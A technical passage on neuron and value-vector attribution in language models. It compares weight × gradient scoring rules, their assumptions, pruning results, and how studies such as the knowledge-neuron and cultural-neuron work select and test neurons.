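*LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) provides the most direct comparison in language models. It groups each neuron's gate, up and value vectors, and does something similar for attention heads. It then computes weight × gradient for each parameter, using the next-token loss on ten short texts. Within each set of weights, it either adds the signed parameter scores and takes the absolute value of the sum, or adds their absolute values. It then deletes the groups with the lowest scores. The table gives the average accuracy on multiple-choice tests after deletion, without retraining.

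| How groups were scored | LLaMA-7B, 20% pruned | Vicuna-7B, 20% pruned | ChatGLM-6B, 10% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 63.3% | 62.8% | 47.1% |
| Signs kept within each set of weights | 53.3% | 52.8% | 46.2% |
| Signs dropped for every parameter | 56.7% | 56.3% | 36.5% |
| Random choice | 52.7% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

Dropping the signs worked better than keeping them in LLaMA and Vicuna, where keeping them was hardly better than random choice. In ChatGLM, keeping the signs worked better, and dropping them did far worse than random choice. Ma and colleagues report this reversal but don't explain it.

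Absolute sums probably did better in the first two models because of the task. Ten texts are a small sample, and pruning removes a fifth of the model at once. A signed sum near zero may mean that large positive and negative parameter scores happened to cancel on those texts, and they may not cancel on other texts or once other neurons are gone. A small absolute sum rules out such cancellation. The problem is less serious when measuring how much one vector contributes to one behaviour, because the other vectors stay in place and the prompts are the ones of interest.

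Ma and colleagues also tried four ways to combine the scores within a group: their sum, their product, their maximum, and "last-only", which uses just the score of the last weights to act (the value vector, for a feed-forward neuron). If the gate used ReLU and absolute values were taken only after adding up each vector's signed parameter scores, all three vectors in a neuron would have the same score, $|s|$. The four rules would then give $3|s|$, $|s|^3$, $|s|$ and $|s|$, and so rank neurons identically. Any differences between the rules in LLaMA must therefore come from the SiLU gate, the attention heads, or taking absolute values before adding.

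On one collection of Wikipedia articles, the pruned model's perplexity was 63 with the maximum, 66 with the sum, 78 with the product and 130 with last-only. Yet last-only had the highest accuracy on all three question-answering tests that Ma and colleagues report, by about a percentage point or less over the next best rule. They chose the sum as a compromise. They also applied last-only to attention heads, so its high perplexity isn't necessarily due to how it scores neurons.

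Whatever the rule, a pruning method has to delete a neuron's vectors together. When Ma and colleagues pruned each matrix by its own scores, so that one neuron could lose its key vector and another its value vector, perplexity rose from 19 to over 68,000. Fang and colleagues found a similar but less uniform pattern in image networks, which they trained to push unimportant weights towards zero before pruning. In VGG-19, average accuracy was 70.6% when they treated coupled layers as a group and 40.6% when they treated each layer alone. But when they removed the same fraction of every layer, the gap was only about one percentage point. Most of the damage thus seems to have come from pruning some layers too heavily rather than from choosing the wrong neurons within a layer.

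There is less evidence for the other rules. Ai and colleagues didn't compare absolute sums with signed ones, but they did compare target scores, computing the same absolute sums from the training loss and from the model's highest logits. With a fifth of Llama 3.1 8B removed, average accuracy was 51.3% with the loss and 55.1% with the logits. The pruned model solved 10.8% of a set of programming problems with the loss and 23.8% with the logits. The differences between the two targets are as large as those between adding rules in LLaMA. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues tested their method only on a small image classifier, and compared different ways of contrasting the examples to forget with those to keep. They didn't test the average of the top $h$ scores against other rules.

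Molchanov and colleagues come closest to testing what attribution needs, because they removed units one at a time. Their units were filters in image networks, not feed-forward neurons. They measured how much the loss changed without each filter and correlated the resulting ranking with several scores. The square of the signed sum, computed with gates, had an average rank correlation within layers of 0.87 in ResNet-101, 0.97 in VGG-11 and 0.85 in DenseNet-201. The sum of squares over a filter's weights had correlations of 0.74, 0.63 and 0.84 in the same networks.

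This favours keeping the signs, although the two scores are also measured in different places. The gates come after batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output to a standard size, and the filters' weights come before it. In the first convolution of each block of a smaller network, ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.96 with the gate after normalisation but only 0.28 with the gate before it. Tanaka and colleagues' analysis explains the low figure. Batch normalisation undoes any rescaling of the weights that lead into it, so the signed sum over those weights is exactly zero, and a score based on it can reflect little besides noise.

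Molchanov and colleagues point out that signed sums can fail more generally for large sets of parameters, because the average gradient of the loss is close to zero at the end of training. Neither problem applies to most value vectors. Training didn't minimise the logit difference on the chosen prompts, so the gradient of that difference needn't be close to zero. And in most transformers, the next normalisation step acts on the whole residual stream, so it doesn't undo a change to one vector. In models that normalise a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the stream, the signed sums for all the layer's value vectors do add up to nearly zero, but the sum for a single vector needn't be close to zero.

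They also squared the gate score for each image before averaging, so that scores from different images couldn't cancel. This lowered the within-layer correlation from 0.87 to 0.81 or 0.82 in ResNet-101 but raised it from 0.85 to 0.90 in DenseNet-201. One would expect the version that allows cancellation to do better, because the true effect they measured was the change in the average loss, where opposite effects on different images offset each other. They don't explain why DenseNet-201 is an exception.

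## What adding the scores assumes

In the three-vector example, the signed sums matched the true effects of deletion because the target score was a linear function of the layer's output. In a real model, attention, normalisation and later activation functions make that relationship nonlinear. A signed sum is then an estimate of the effect, and its accuracy depends on several assumptions. Adding the scores of different vectors requires more assumptions. Most of these assumptions are easy to check for a short list of vectors, but not for every vector in a model.

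### Small changes

A gradient describes what happens when a parameter changes slightly, but deleting a parameter changes it by 100%. The next term of the Taylor series shows what the gradient leaves out. With all derivatives taken at the actual value vector $v$,

$$T(v) - T(0) = \sum_d v_d\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial v_d} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{d,e} v_d\, v_e\, H_{de} \;+\; \text{higher-order terms}, \qquad H_{de} = \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial v_d\,\partial v_e}.$$

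The first sum is the signed sum of weight × gradient. $H$ is the Hessian, the square matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change.

In the earlier example with two possible answers, a single vector gives the right answer a logit lead of 4. Removing the vector lowers the log-probability of that answer by 0.675, but the first-order estimate of the drop is 0.07. The second derivative with respect to the lead is −0.0177, so the second-order term adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 16 \times 0.0177 = 0.14$. This raises the estimate to 0.21, which is still less than a third of the true effect.

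Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define a reliability score as the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A high score is a warning sign. Here it is about 2, so one shouldn't trust the estimate. Computing the score doesn't require the whole Hessian, because a second backward pass gives the product of the Hessian with any chosen direction. One can also split the removal into several smaller steps and correct each one separately. Four steps give 0.64 in this example.

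In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on the reliability score caught 89% of the attention heads and neurons whose estimates were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. How well the correction worked depended on the task. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name which of two people receives an object, the average error for its most important attention heads fell from 20% to 8% with one step and to 3.5% with five. On factual prompts, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. This is odd, because the method should converge on the true effect with enough steps.

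For single neurons, the correction removed 56–67% of the error when Zhang and Wang scored the input to the activation function, but only 2–7% when they scored its output. They attribute the small gain to the target score being nearly linear in the output. If so, a linear approximation should work well for value vectors, since the output is the value vector's coefficient. But a small gain could also mean that most of the error lies in higher-order terms. The difference between the two results also fits poorly with their main conclusion that the error comes from later layers rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. Both cases involve the same later layers and differ only in whether the neuron's activation function is included.

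The other remedy is to follow the gradient all the way to zero. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, shrank the weights of neurons in an image classifier and found that some gradients rose sharply on the way, so deleting a neuron that looked unimportant at first could hurt accuracy. They then pruned the classifier, scoring each neuron by the size of its weights times the size of its gradient. With 75% of the parameters gone, accuracy was 92.4% when they calculated the score only at the original weights and 93.2% when they summed it along the path. With 90% gone, accuracy was 10% (chance level) and 85.4% respectively. First-order scores may therefore be good enough for choosing the first neurons to remove but fail badly later. The experiment doesn't test signed sums, because its scores use only the sizes of the weights and gradients, not their signs.

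### No interaction inside a vector

The double sum in the Taylor series has a term for every pair of parameters. When $d = e$, the term lies on the Hessian's diagonal and involves one parameter. The other terms are interactions, which measure how deleting one parameter changes the effect of deleting another. For a value vector with 4,096 parameters, the Hessian has 4,096 diagonal entries and about 16.8 million off the diagonal.

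Measuring the exact effect of deleting each parameter separately and adding up the results leaves out interactions between parameters. To second order, the total includes the diagonal terms of the Hessian but not the off-diagonal ones. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, deliberately makes this simplification by treating the off-diagonal terms as zero.

Adding the scores can give twice the true effect, as a small example shows. Let the target score be the product of two output coordinates, $T = o_1 o_2$, and let one neuron with coefficient 1 and value vector $(1, 1)$ produce the whole output. The target score is then 1, and deleting either parameter lowers it to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2. Deleting the whole vector also lowers the score to 0, so the true effect is 1. The signed sum of weight × gradient is also 2. The Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere,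 so the full second-order term is 1, and subtracting it from 2 gives the true effect.

Transformers always contain some interactions of this kind, because each normalisation step divides every coordinate of the residual stream by a number that depends on all of them.

Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, recover many of the missing terms. For each parameter $\theta_i$ they compute

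$$\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial \theta_i\,\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_i\,\theta_j,$$

with the training loss as $T$, and they do so without ever storing the Hessian. Their theorems cover pairs of parameters in different layers of weights, either where one layer feeds into the other or where the model multiplies the outputs of the two, as attention does. This includes interactions between a neuron's key vector and its value vector, and between a value vector and the weights that later read what it wrote. It doesn't include interactions between two entries of the same value vector, which belong to the same weight matrix. The sum also runs over all parameters in the connected layers, including those that nobody intends to delete, so it isn't a second-order estimate for deleting one vector.

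Sun and colleagues compared several scores with the measured effect of removing single neurons from an image network. Within layers, their score had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true effect on one dataset, compared with 0.29 for a first-order score. On another dataset, the figures were 0.42 and 0.41. These results are modest, and none come from language models.

For a value vector, there is a simpler way to include the interactions. If one multiplies the whole vector by a single number $\alpha$, then at $\alpha = 1$

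$$\frac{d^2 T}{d\alpha^2} = \sum_{d,e} v_d\, v_e\, H_{de}.$$

One Hessian-vector product therefore gives the sum of all 16.8 million terms. Ablating the neuron also includes the higher-order terms. Interactions within a vector are a problem only for methods that compute its score by scoring each parameter separately.

### No interaction between vectors

Even exact scores for whole vectors may not add up. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes

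$$T = \min(1,\, a + b).$$

Let $a$ and $b$ be the contributions of two value vectors, both equal to 1. Their sum is 2, which is past the point where the target score stops rising, so both gradients are 0. Removing either vector leaves a sum of 1 and doesn't change the target score, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. Gradients and separate ablations therefore both give each vector a score of 0, even though the two vectors matter together. A second-order correction doesn't help, because the target score is constant around $a = b = 1$ and so its second derivatives are also 0.

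Joint integrated gradients do detect the vectors. When both contributions equal $\alpha$ and grow together from 0 to 1, the target score is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each contribution is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 after that, so each vector gets a score of one half. The scores add up to the joint effect, although neither equals the effect of removing that vector alone.

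Some groups of neurons in language models behave much like this. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six changed most predictions substantially. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case in two small Llama models. Each had four critical neurons. Masking any three or fewer did only mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

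Separate effects can also be measurable but add up to less than the joint effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies eleven attention heads in GPT-2 small, some of which take over when others are missing. The effects of removing them one at a time add up to 0.67, but removing them all together has an effect of 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the sum and the joint effect are about equal. So a test on random components can overstate how well additivity holds for the components that matter.

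In other groups, the joint effect is smaller than the sum. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their coefficients with those from a question about the first step alone, here the name of the country. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. On average, a subset's effect was about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Only 1–2% of pairs interacted strongly enough to pass the study's threshold, but 12 neurons form 66 pairs, so many weaker interactions can add up to a considerable error.

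The practical check is to ablate the whole set at once and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects. A much larger joint effect suggests the vectors are backups for one another. A smaller one suggests they depend on each other or the target score has levelled off. This check takes one extra run per set. Testing all pairs of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 105 billion runs, which makes it impractical to rule out missed backups among the vectors with low scores.

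### Meaningful coordinates

An absolute sum treats each of a value vector's 4,096 coordinates as a separate quantity, but the choice of coordinates for the residual stream is largely arbitrary. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's outputs.

Let $Q$ be a rotation. Replace every value vector $v$ by $Qv$ and every key vector $k$ by $Qk$, and rotate the embeddings and attention weights to match. The residual stream $x$ then becomes $Qx$. Because rotations preserve dot products,

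$$(Qx)\cdot(Qk) = x \cdot k,$$

so every coefficient stays the same, and so do the logits. *QuaRot* (2024) applies the same argument to gated layers.

RMSNorm divides by the vector's root mean square, which a rotation preserves, but it also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, so one has to fold those numbers into the next weights before rotating. This changes the key vectors but not the value vectors. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by building the subtraction into the preceding weights.

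A rotation turns the gradient along with the value vector, so their dot product stays the same, and so does the signed sum. The absolute sum is made up of the separate products of coordinates, which change.

In the three-vector example, $v_1 = (3, -1)$ has a coefficient of 2, and the gradient is $(1, 2)$. Its parameter scores are 6 and −4, so the absolute sum is 10. If we rotate the stream so that the gradient lies along the first axis, the gradient becomes $(\sqrt{5}, 0)$. The first coordinate of $v_1$ becomes $1/\sqrt{5}$, and its score is $2 \times \sqrt{5} \times 1/\sqrt{5} = 2$. The second coordinate has a gradient of 0, so its score is 0 whatever its value. The absolute sum falls from 10 to 2, although the model still computes the same function.

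The rotation also changes the ranking. The absolute sums of the three vectors were 10, 3 and 1, so $v_1$ ranked first. After the rotation they are 2, 3 and 1, the same as the signed sums, and $v_2$ ranks first. Other rotations would raise the absolute sum of $v_1$ to as much as 14.1, which is its coefficient times the lengths of the vector and the gradient. Sums of squared parameter scores and the largest parameter score also depend on the rotation.

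Such rotations are common. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate models to make them easier to shrink, and QuaRot rotates them so they can be stored with fewer bits. Before any shrinking or rounding, the original and the rotated copy would give the same output for every prompt, but absolute sums could rank their value vectors differently.

An absolute sum makes sense only if all the original coordinates are meaningful. Training may give them some meaning, and Kobayashi and colleagues found a few coordinates with unusually large values in GPT-2's feed-forward outputs, but this is weak evidence that all the coordinates are meaningful. Anyone who wants a score without a sign can add the signed parameter scores first and then take the absolute value of the total, which no rotation changes.

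The activation function rules out such rotations among the neurons' coefficients, so treating a neuron as a unit is much better justified than treating a coordinate of its value vector as one.

### Comparable scale

A value vector's length is also partly a convention. Take a ReLU neuron without a bias, multiply its key vector by a positive number $c$, and divide its value vector by $c$. Since ReLU only cuts off negative numbers, the coefficient becomes $c$ times as large, and the neuron's contribution stays the same:

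$$(c\,m)\,\frac{v}{c} = m\,v.$$

In a gated layer, the same works for the up vector and the value vector, whatever function the gate uses.

This changes any score based on only one of the two factors. The value vector's length is divided by $c$ and the coefficient is multiplied by $c$, so rankings by length and by coefficient size shift in opposite directions. The gradient of each value-vector parameter is also multiplied by $c$, so the sum of squared gradients is multiplied by $c^2$. In the three-vector example, this sum is 20 for $v_1$ and 5 for $v_2$. Setting $c = 1/3$ for the first neuron lowers its score to 2.2 and puts $v_2$ ahead, although neither neuron's behaviour has changed.

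Weight × gradient is immune because the parameter shrinks by the same factor by which its gradient grows. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* gives a neat explanation:

$$\theta\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial T}{\partial \log|\theta|}.$$

The score therefore measures sensitivity to relative changes. If a parameter has a score of 3, increasing it by 1% raises the target score by about 0.03, regardless of the parameter's units. In the same study, masking about 1,500 parameters with extreme weight × gradient scores, 0.5 in every million, brought LLaMA 3.2 3B's performance close to zero on most tests. Masking the same number chosen by weight or gradient alone did less damage. So the product seems useful even for deletion, although the formula guarantees its meaning only for small relative changes.

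### A sensible zero

Deleting a value vector means setting its coefficient to zero, but zero may be a very unusual value for that coefficient. Yavuz gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose the right capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were nearly additive and carried over to new questions.

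But when Yavuz gave the neurons their coefficients from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The original coefficients had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed from their averages over the other questions by only 0.12. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital.

Coefficient × gradient makes the same mistake. Writing $\bar{m}_i$ for the neuron's average coefficient, one can split its score into two parts:

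$$m_i\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial m_i} = (m_i - \bar{m}_i)\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial m_i} + \bar{m}_i\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial m_i}.$$

Only the first part depends on what is special about this prompt's coefficient. With Yavuz's typical figures, that part would make up about 5% of the score.

The choice of zero is again partly a convention. One could subtract $\bar{m}_i$ from each coefficient and add the constant vector $\sum_i \bar{m}_i v_i$ to the layer's bias. The layer's output would not change, but a coefficient of zero would now correspond to its original average.

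This is a particular problem for scores built from parameters, because weight × gradient always compares the vector with zero. Using another comparison state requires working from the coefficients. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison state by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

Shilov and colleagues dealt with the problem by leaving 17 "always on" neurons out of the groups they were looking for. They ranked neurons by the absolute value of coefficient × gradient, and each of these 17 was among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of prompts.

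The choice between zero and average coefficients doesn't always matter much. Li and Subramani repeated their neuron experiments with averages in place of zeros, and their main findings held. For neurons shared by at least half of a task's prompts, the accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they scored the neurons. Running both ablations on one's own list of vectors is the safest way to find out whether the choice matters for that list.

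### The impossibility theorem

Joint integrated gradients avoid several of these problems and satisfy conservation. But conservation does not guarantee that they are reliable, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024).

Their theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy conservation, which they call completeness, and linearity. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both have these properties. SHAP is a popular method that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

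Suppose someone wants to use a feature's score to decide between two possible behaviours near the feature's current value, such as whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases slightly. The theorem has two conditions:

- The comparison state must lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions with either behaviour inside that range and simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

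Then no test based on the score can beat random guessing in the worst case. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all the models in question, of correctly recognising one behaviour, and let specificity be the same for the other. By the theorem, their sum is at most 1, which a coin flip achieves.

An example with one neuron shows why. Suppose its coefficient is 2 and the target score is 1, while both are 0 in the comparison state. Conservation then requires the neuron's score to be 1. But as the coefficient increased from 0 to 2, the target score could have risen steadily to 1, or climbed to 1.5 and then fallen back to 1. In the second case, increasing the coefficient further would probably lower the target score, despite the positive attribution. The neuron's score depends only on the two endpoints, so it doesn't indicate the slope at either.

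A positive joint integrated gradient for a neuron therefore doesn't show that strengthening its value vector would strengthen the behaviour, nor does a score of zero show that the behaviour is insensitive to the vector. This probably applies to most published "knowledge neuron" scores, which seem to come from scaling whole layers together.

Some neuron scores are still useful despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient answers questions about sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't cover coefficient × gradient, because that score generally lacks conservation. It doesn't cover separate ablation either, because in the $\min(1, a+b)$ example the ablation scores add up to 0 while the joint effect is 1. The theorem's first condition also fails if the question is what happens when a coefficient goes to zero, because the range of changes then includes the comparison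 state. In that case, integrated gradients give exactly the right answer for one coefficient moving alone.

The theorem also concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, whereas a researcher usually has one trained model and can run it. Trained models might behave much better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, and integrated gradients and SHAP were still close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. However, these experiments scored input features and tested the effects of small changes rather than removal.

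*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features individually can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scoring them in groups can succeed. This fits the "an" neurons, whose importance shows only when they are removed together.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and then choosing a method that optimises it directly, even if that means running the model many times. Learned masks are one such method, because their scores are trained on the ablation test itself. Someone who wants to know whether strengthening a vector makes an answer more likely can strengthen it and run the model. But each new question needs new runs, and a set of vectors that is good for one task may be poor for another.

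### Which rules need which assumptions

The table shows what each rule needs for its scores to represent the effects of removal. The column on interactions between vectors applies only when one adds the scores of several vectors. Absolute sums and sums of squares ignore cancellation even when every assumption holds.

| Rule | Small changes | No interaction inside a vector | No interaction between vectors | Meaningful coordinates | Comparable scale | Sensible zero |
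|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of weight × gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Absolute sum or sum of squares of weight × gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum of squared gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of single-parameter deletion effects | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zero ablation of each vector | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ablation of each vector to its average | No | No | Yes | No | No | No, but needs suitable texts for the average |
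| Joint integrated gradients from zero | No | No | Not for the whole layer's total, but yes for single vectors or subsets | No | No | Yes |

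## Choosing a set of vectors and testing it

Scoring gives every value vector a separate number at each token of each prompt. Editing a model, or claiming that particular vectors support a behaviour, requires a short list of vectors. To produce that list, researchers combine the scores, filter out neurons that matter for other reasons, and choose a cutoff. These choices can affect the result as much as the scoring method does.

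### Combining scores over tokens and prompts

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that help six open models answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. One question asks for a common snack among preschool children in the UK. The target score is $P_q$, the probability of the correct answer to question $q$. For neuron $i$ at token $t$, let $z_{i,t} = x \cdot \mathrm{gate}_i$ be the input to the neuron's gate. The neuron's overall score is

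$$S_i = \sum_q P_q \, \max_t \left( z_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial P_q}{\partial z_{i,t}} \right).$$

This method applies coefficient × gradient to the gate's input instead of the whole coefficient. Setting either the gate's input or the whole coefficient to zero removes the neuron's contribution. Yamamoto and colleagues score units in the attention layers the same way.

The weight $P_q$ makes confident answers count for more. Since $\partial P = P\,\partial \log P$, the gradient of a probability already contains that probability as a factor, so an effect on the log-probability is weighted by $P_q^2$. If a neuron has the same effect on the log-probability of two answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the first counts nine times as much as the second.

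Taking the maximum over tokens affected the result much more. In Gemma 3 12B, Yamamoto and colleagues compared it with the mean over tokens and with a parameter score, which sums weight × gradient over the gate vector's parameters. By the same algebra as for value vectors, the parameter score equals the sum of $z_{i,t}\,\partial P_q/\partial z_{i,t}$ over tokens, so it differs from the mean only by a factor of the number of tokens in each prompt. When they removed about 8,100 neurons chosen by each rule, accuracy on cultural questions fell from 64.2% to 59.5% with the mean, 56.5% with the parameter score and 37.9% with the maximum.

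This is surprising, because the sum is the correct first-order estimate of the effect of removing a neuron at every token. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that only a few tokens carry cultural information and the others obscure it. Another likely reason is that they removed thousands of neurons at once. A neuron's helpful and harmful effects at different tokens may cancel in the intact model but not in one that has lost many other neurons. A similar reason probably explains why absolute sums did better than signed sums in pruning LLaMA. The maximum is still a poor estimate for a single neuron, because it ignores the neuron's effects at other tokens.

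Another approach is to average the examples before scoring. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) averages the final-layer vectors of 2,000 sentences into one "concept vector" and feeds it to GPT-2 large as if it were an input token. It then measures how removing each neuron changes the log-probabilities of a list of related words, so the number of runs no longer grows with the number of examples. However, the model never receives such an average as input in normal use. The score also sums absolute changes, so it doesn't show whether removing a neuron makes the words more or less likely.

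### Control prompts and thresholds

A neuron can score highly on cultural questions because it helps the model choose between lettered options, whatever the question is about. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore scored every neuron again on prompts that contained only the instructions and answer options, and subtracted this score from the original. When they skipped this step in Gemma 3 12B, removing the selected neurons hurt performance on cultural questions by a similar amount but hurt performance on general questions more. Accuracy on a commonsense test was 70.1% instead of 75.1%, even though fewer neurons were removed.

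Neurons that merely respond to country names are another problem, because every cultural question names a country. To find them, Yamamoto and colleagues wrote reading exercises whose answer is a country mentioned in the passage, and excluded the 1% of neurons that scored highest on these. In Llama 3.1 8B, this ruled out roughly 700 of about 5,000 candidates. Without the exclusion, removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on new exercises of this kind from 100% to 0%; with it, accuracy was 96%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model that scored 0% had probably stopped producing usable answers.

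They kept the top 1% of feed-forward neurons and the top 0.2% of attention units. In Gemma 3 12B, going from 1% to 3% of feed-forward neurons lowered scores by another 2.6 points on cultural questions but 5.9 on commonsense ones, so the extra neurons were not specific to culture. They chose the threshold partly by looking at the test questions they report results on, but they did this only in this model and used the same threshold in the other five.

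A single cut-off for the whole model requires scores that are comparable across layers. Coefficient × gradient scores are comparable because they are all in the units of the target score. Integrated gradients that scale one layer at a time are harder to compare, because each score is a share of its own layer's effect. Taking the same number of neurons from each layer avoids the comparison but includes neurons from layers that hardly matter.

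The table shows accuracy after removing the selected neurons, which made up less than 1% of each model's total. The cultural questions are about education, family and holidays, while those used to select the neurons were about food, work and sport. The figures for randomly chosen neurons are averages over ten draws.

| Model | Cultural: intact | Cultural: selected removed | Cultural: random removed | Commonsense: intact | Commonsense: selected removed | Commonsense: random removed |
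|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2% | 37.9% | 63.6% | 79.7% | 75.1% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4% | 40.0% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 79.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0% | 35.8% | 65.5% | 81.8% | 75.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 32.2% | 57.8% | 76.7% | 52.0% | 72.8% |
| Phi-4 | 63.9% | 35.1% | 63.3% | 80.4% | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.0% | 35.5% | 57.6% | 79.7% | 71.9% | 78.9% |

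The drop on unseen topics is large and consistent, so the neurons are clearly not tied to the questions used to select them. They vary in how specific they are to culture. In Llama, commonsense accuracy fell by nearly 25 points. Some commonsense questions involve culture, but the drop seems too large for that to explain it.

The random neurons are also a weak baseline. In Gemma 3 12B, 48% of the selected neurons are in seven of the 48 feed-forward layers, all between layers 7 and 14. If random neurons were spread evenly over the model, about 15% would be in those seven layers. Yamamoto and colleagues don't report matching the random draws to the selected neurons by layer, so part of the difference may come from concentrating the damage in layers that matter for recalling facts.

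A neuron counted as specific to a country only if its score for that country was at least half a standard deviation above its average score across all 16 countries. In nearly every model, removing the neurons selected for China, Mexico or South Korea hurt performance most on questions about that same country. Removing the neurons selected for Mexico also affected performance on questions about Spain more than on questions about most other countries.

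### Keeping what paraphrases share: the knowledge-neuron study

Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind a single fact rather than a whole subject, and they used paraphrases to separate the fact from its wording. Each fact links an entity to an answer, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___", where BERT has to fill in "Dublin". Their dataset had 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, with between eight and nine wordings per kind on average.

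For each prompt, they scored the feed-forward neurons at the blank with integrated gradients and kept those with at least 20% of the highest score. The cutoff therefore depends on the highest-scoring neuron. If the top three scores are 10, 1.9 and 1.8, only the first neuron passes, but if the top score is 5 instead, all three do.

They then kept the neurons that passed for more than 70% of a fact's wordings, assuming that neurons responding to grammar or particular words would differ between wordings. For each kind of fact, they adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 therefore largely results from this procedure and is not evidence that BERT uses about four neurons per fact.

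For comparison, they ran the same steps with the size of the activation as the score.

| | Integrated gradients | Activation size |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when they set the coefficients to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
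| Change when they doubled the coefficients | +31.2% | −1.3% |

The changes are relative, so a drop of 29% takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. The comparison shows that high activation alone doesn't make a neuron important, as Yu and Ananiadou later found in larger models. It doesn't show that the effect is specific to one fact, because it measures only the probability of that fact's correct answer. The neurons might also raise the probability of other cities' names, for instance.

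Dai and colleagues did check the neurons on new text from the web. The average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained the subject and the hidden answer, and 0.019 on sentences that contained the subject and a random hidden word. The neurons for Ireland's capital activated at 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin the country's capital and largest city, but at −0.30 on one about enjoying the "Dublin experience". This suggests that they respond to the relation as well as the name, but the two Dublin sentences are extreme cases, and the check doesn't measure the neurons' effect on the model's predictions for the new text.

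"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also edits value vectors directly. To replace one answer with another, it subtracts the old answer's word embedding from about four value vectors and adds eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when random neurons were edited. The paper also sets 20 value vectors to zero for each of four kinds of fact. Zeroing those for places of birth raised perplexity by 107% on those facts and by 1% on other facts. For places of work, the increases were 141% and 10%. Whether such results show where a model stores knowledge is a separate dispute.

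### What a sound test includes

Choosing a few neurons out of hundreds of thousands favours those that happened to score well on the prompts used for selection. A fair test therefore needs prompts that were not used for selection, preferably with different examples as well as different wording. The threshold and the strength of the edit should also be fixed before the test begins.

Random vectors make a useful comparison only if they resemble the selected ones, because most neurons matter little for any given prompt. The random set should have the same number of neurons in each layer and contributions of similar size on the same prompts. The natural measure of size is the coefficient's absolute value times the value vector's length, since either number alone is partly arbitrary. Several random sets are necessary, because a selected set that is no better than a random one will still beat all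 of five random sets one time in six. With 19 sets, this falls to one time in 20.

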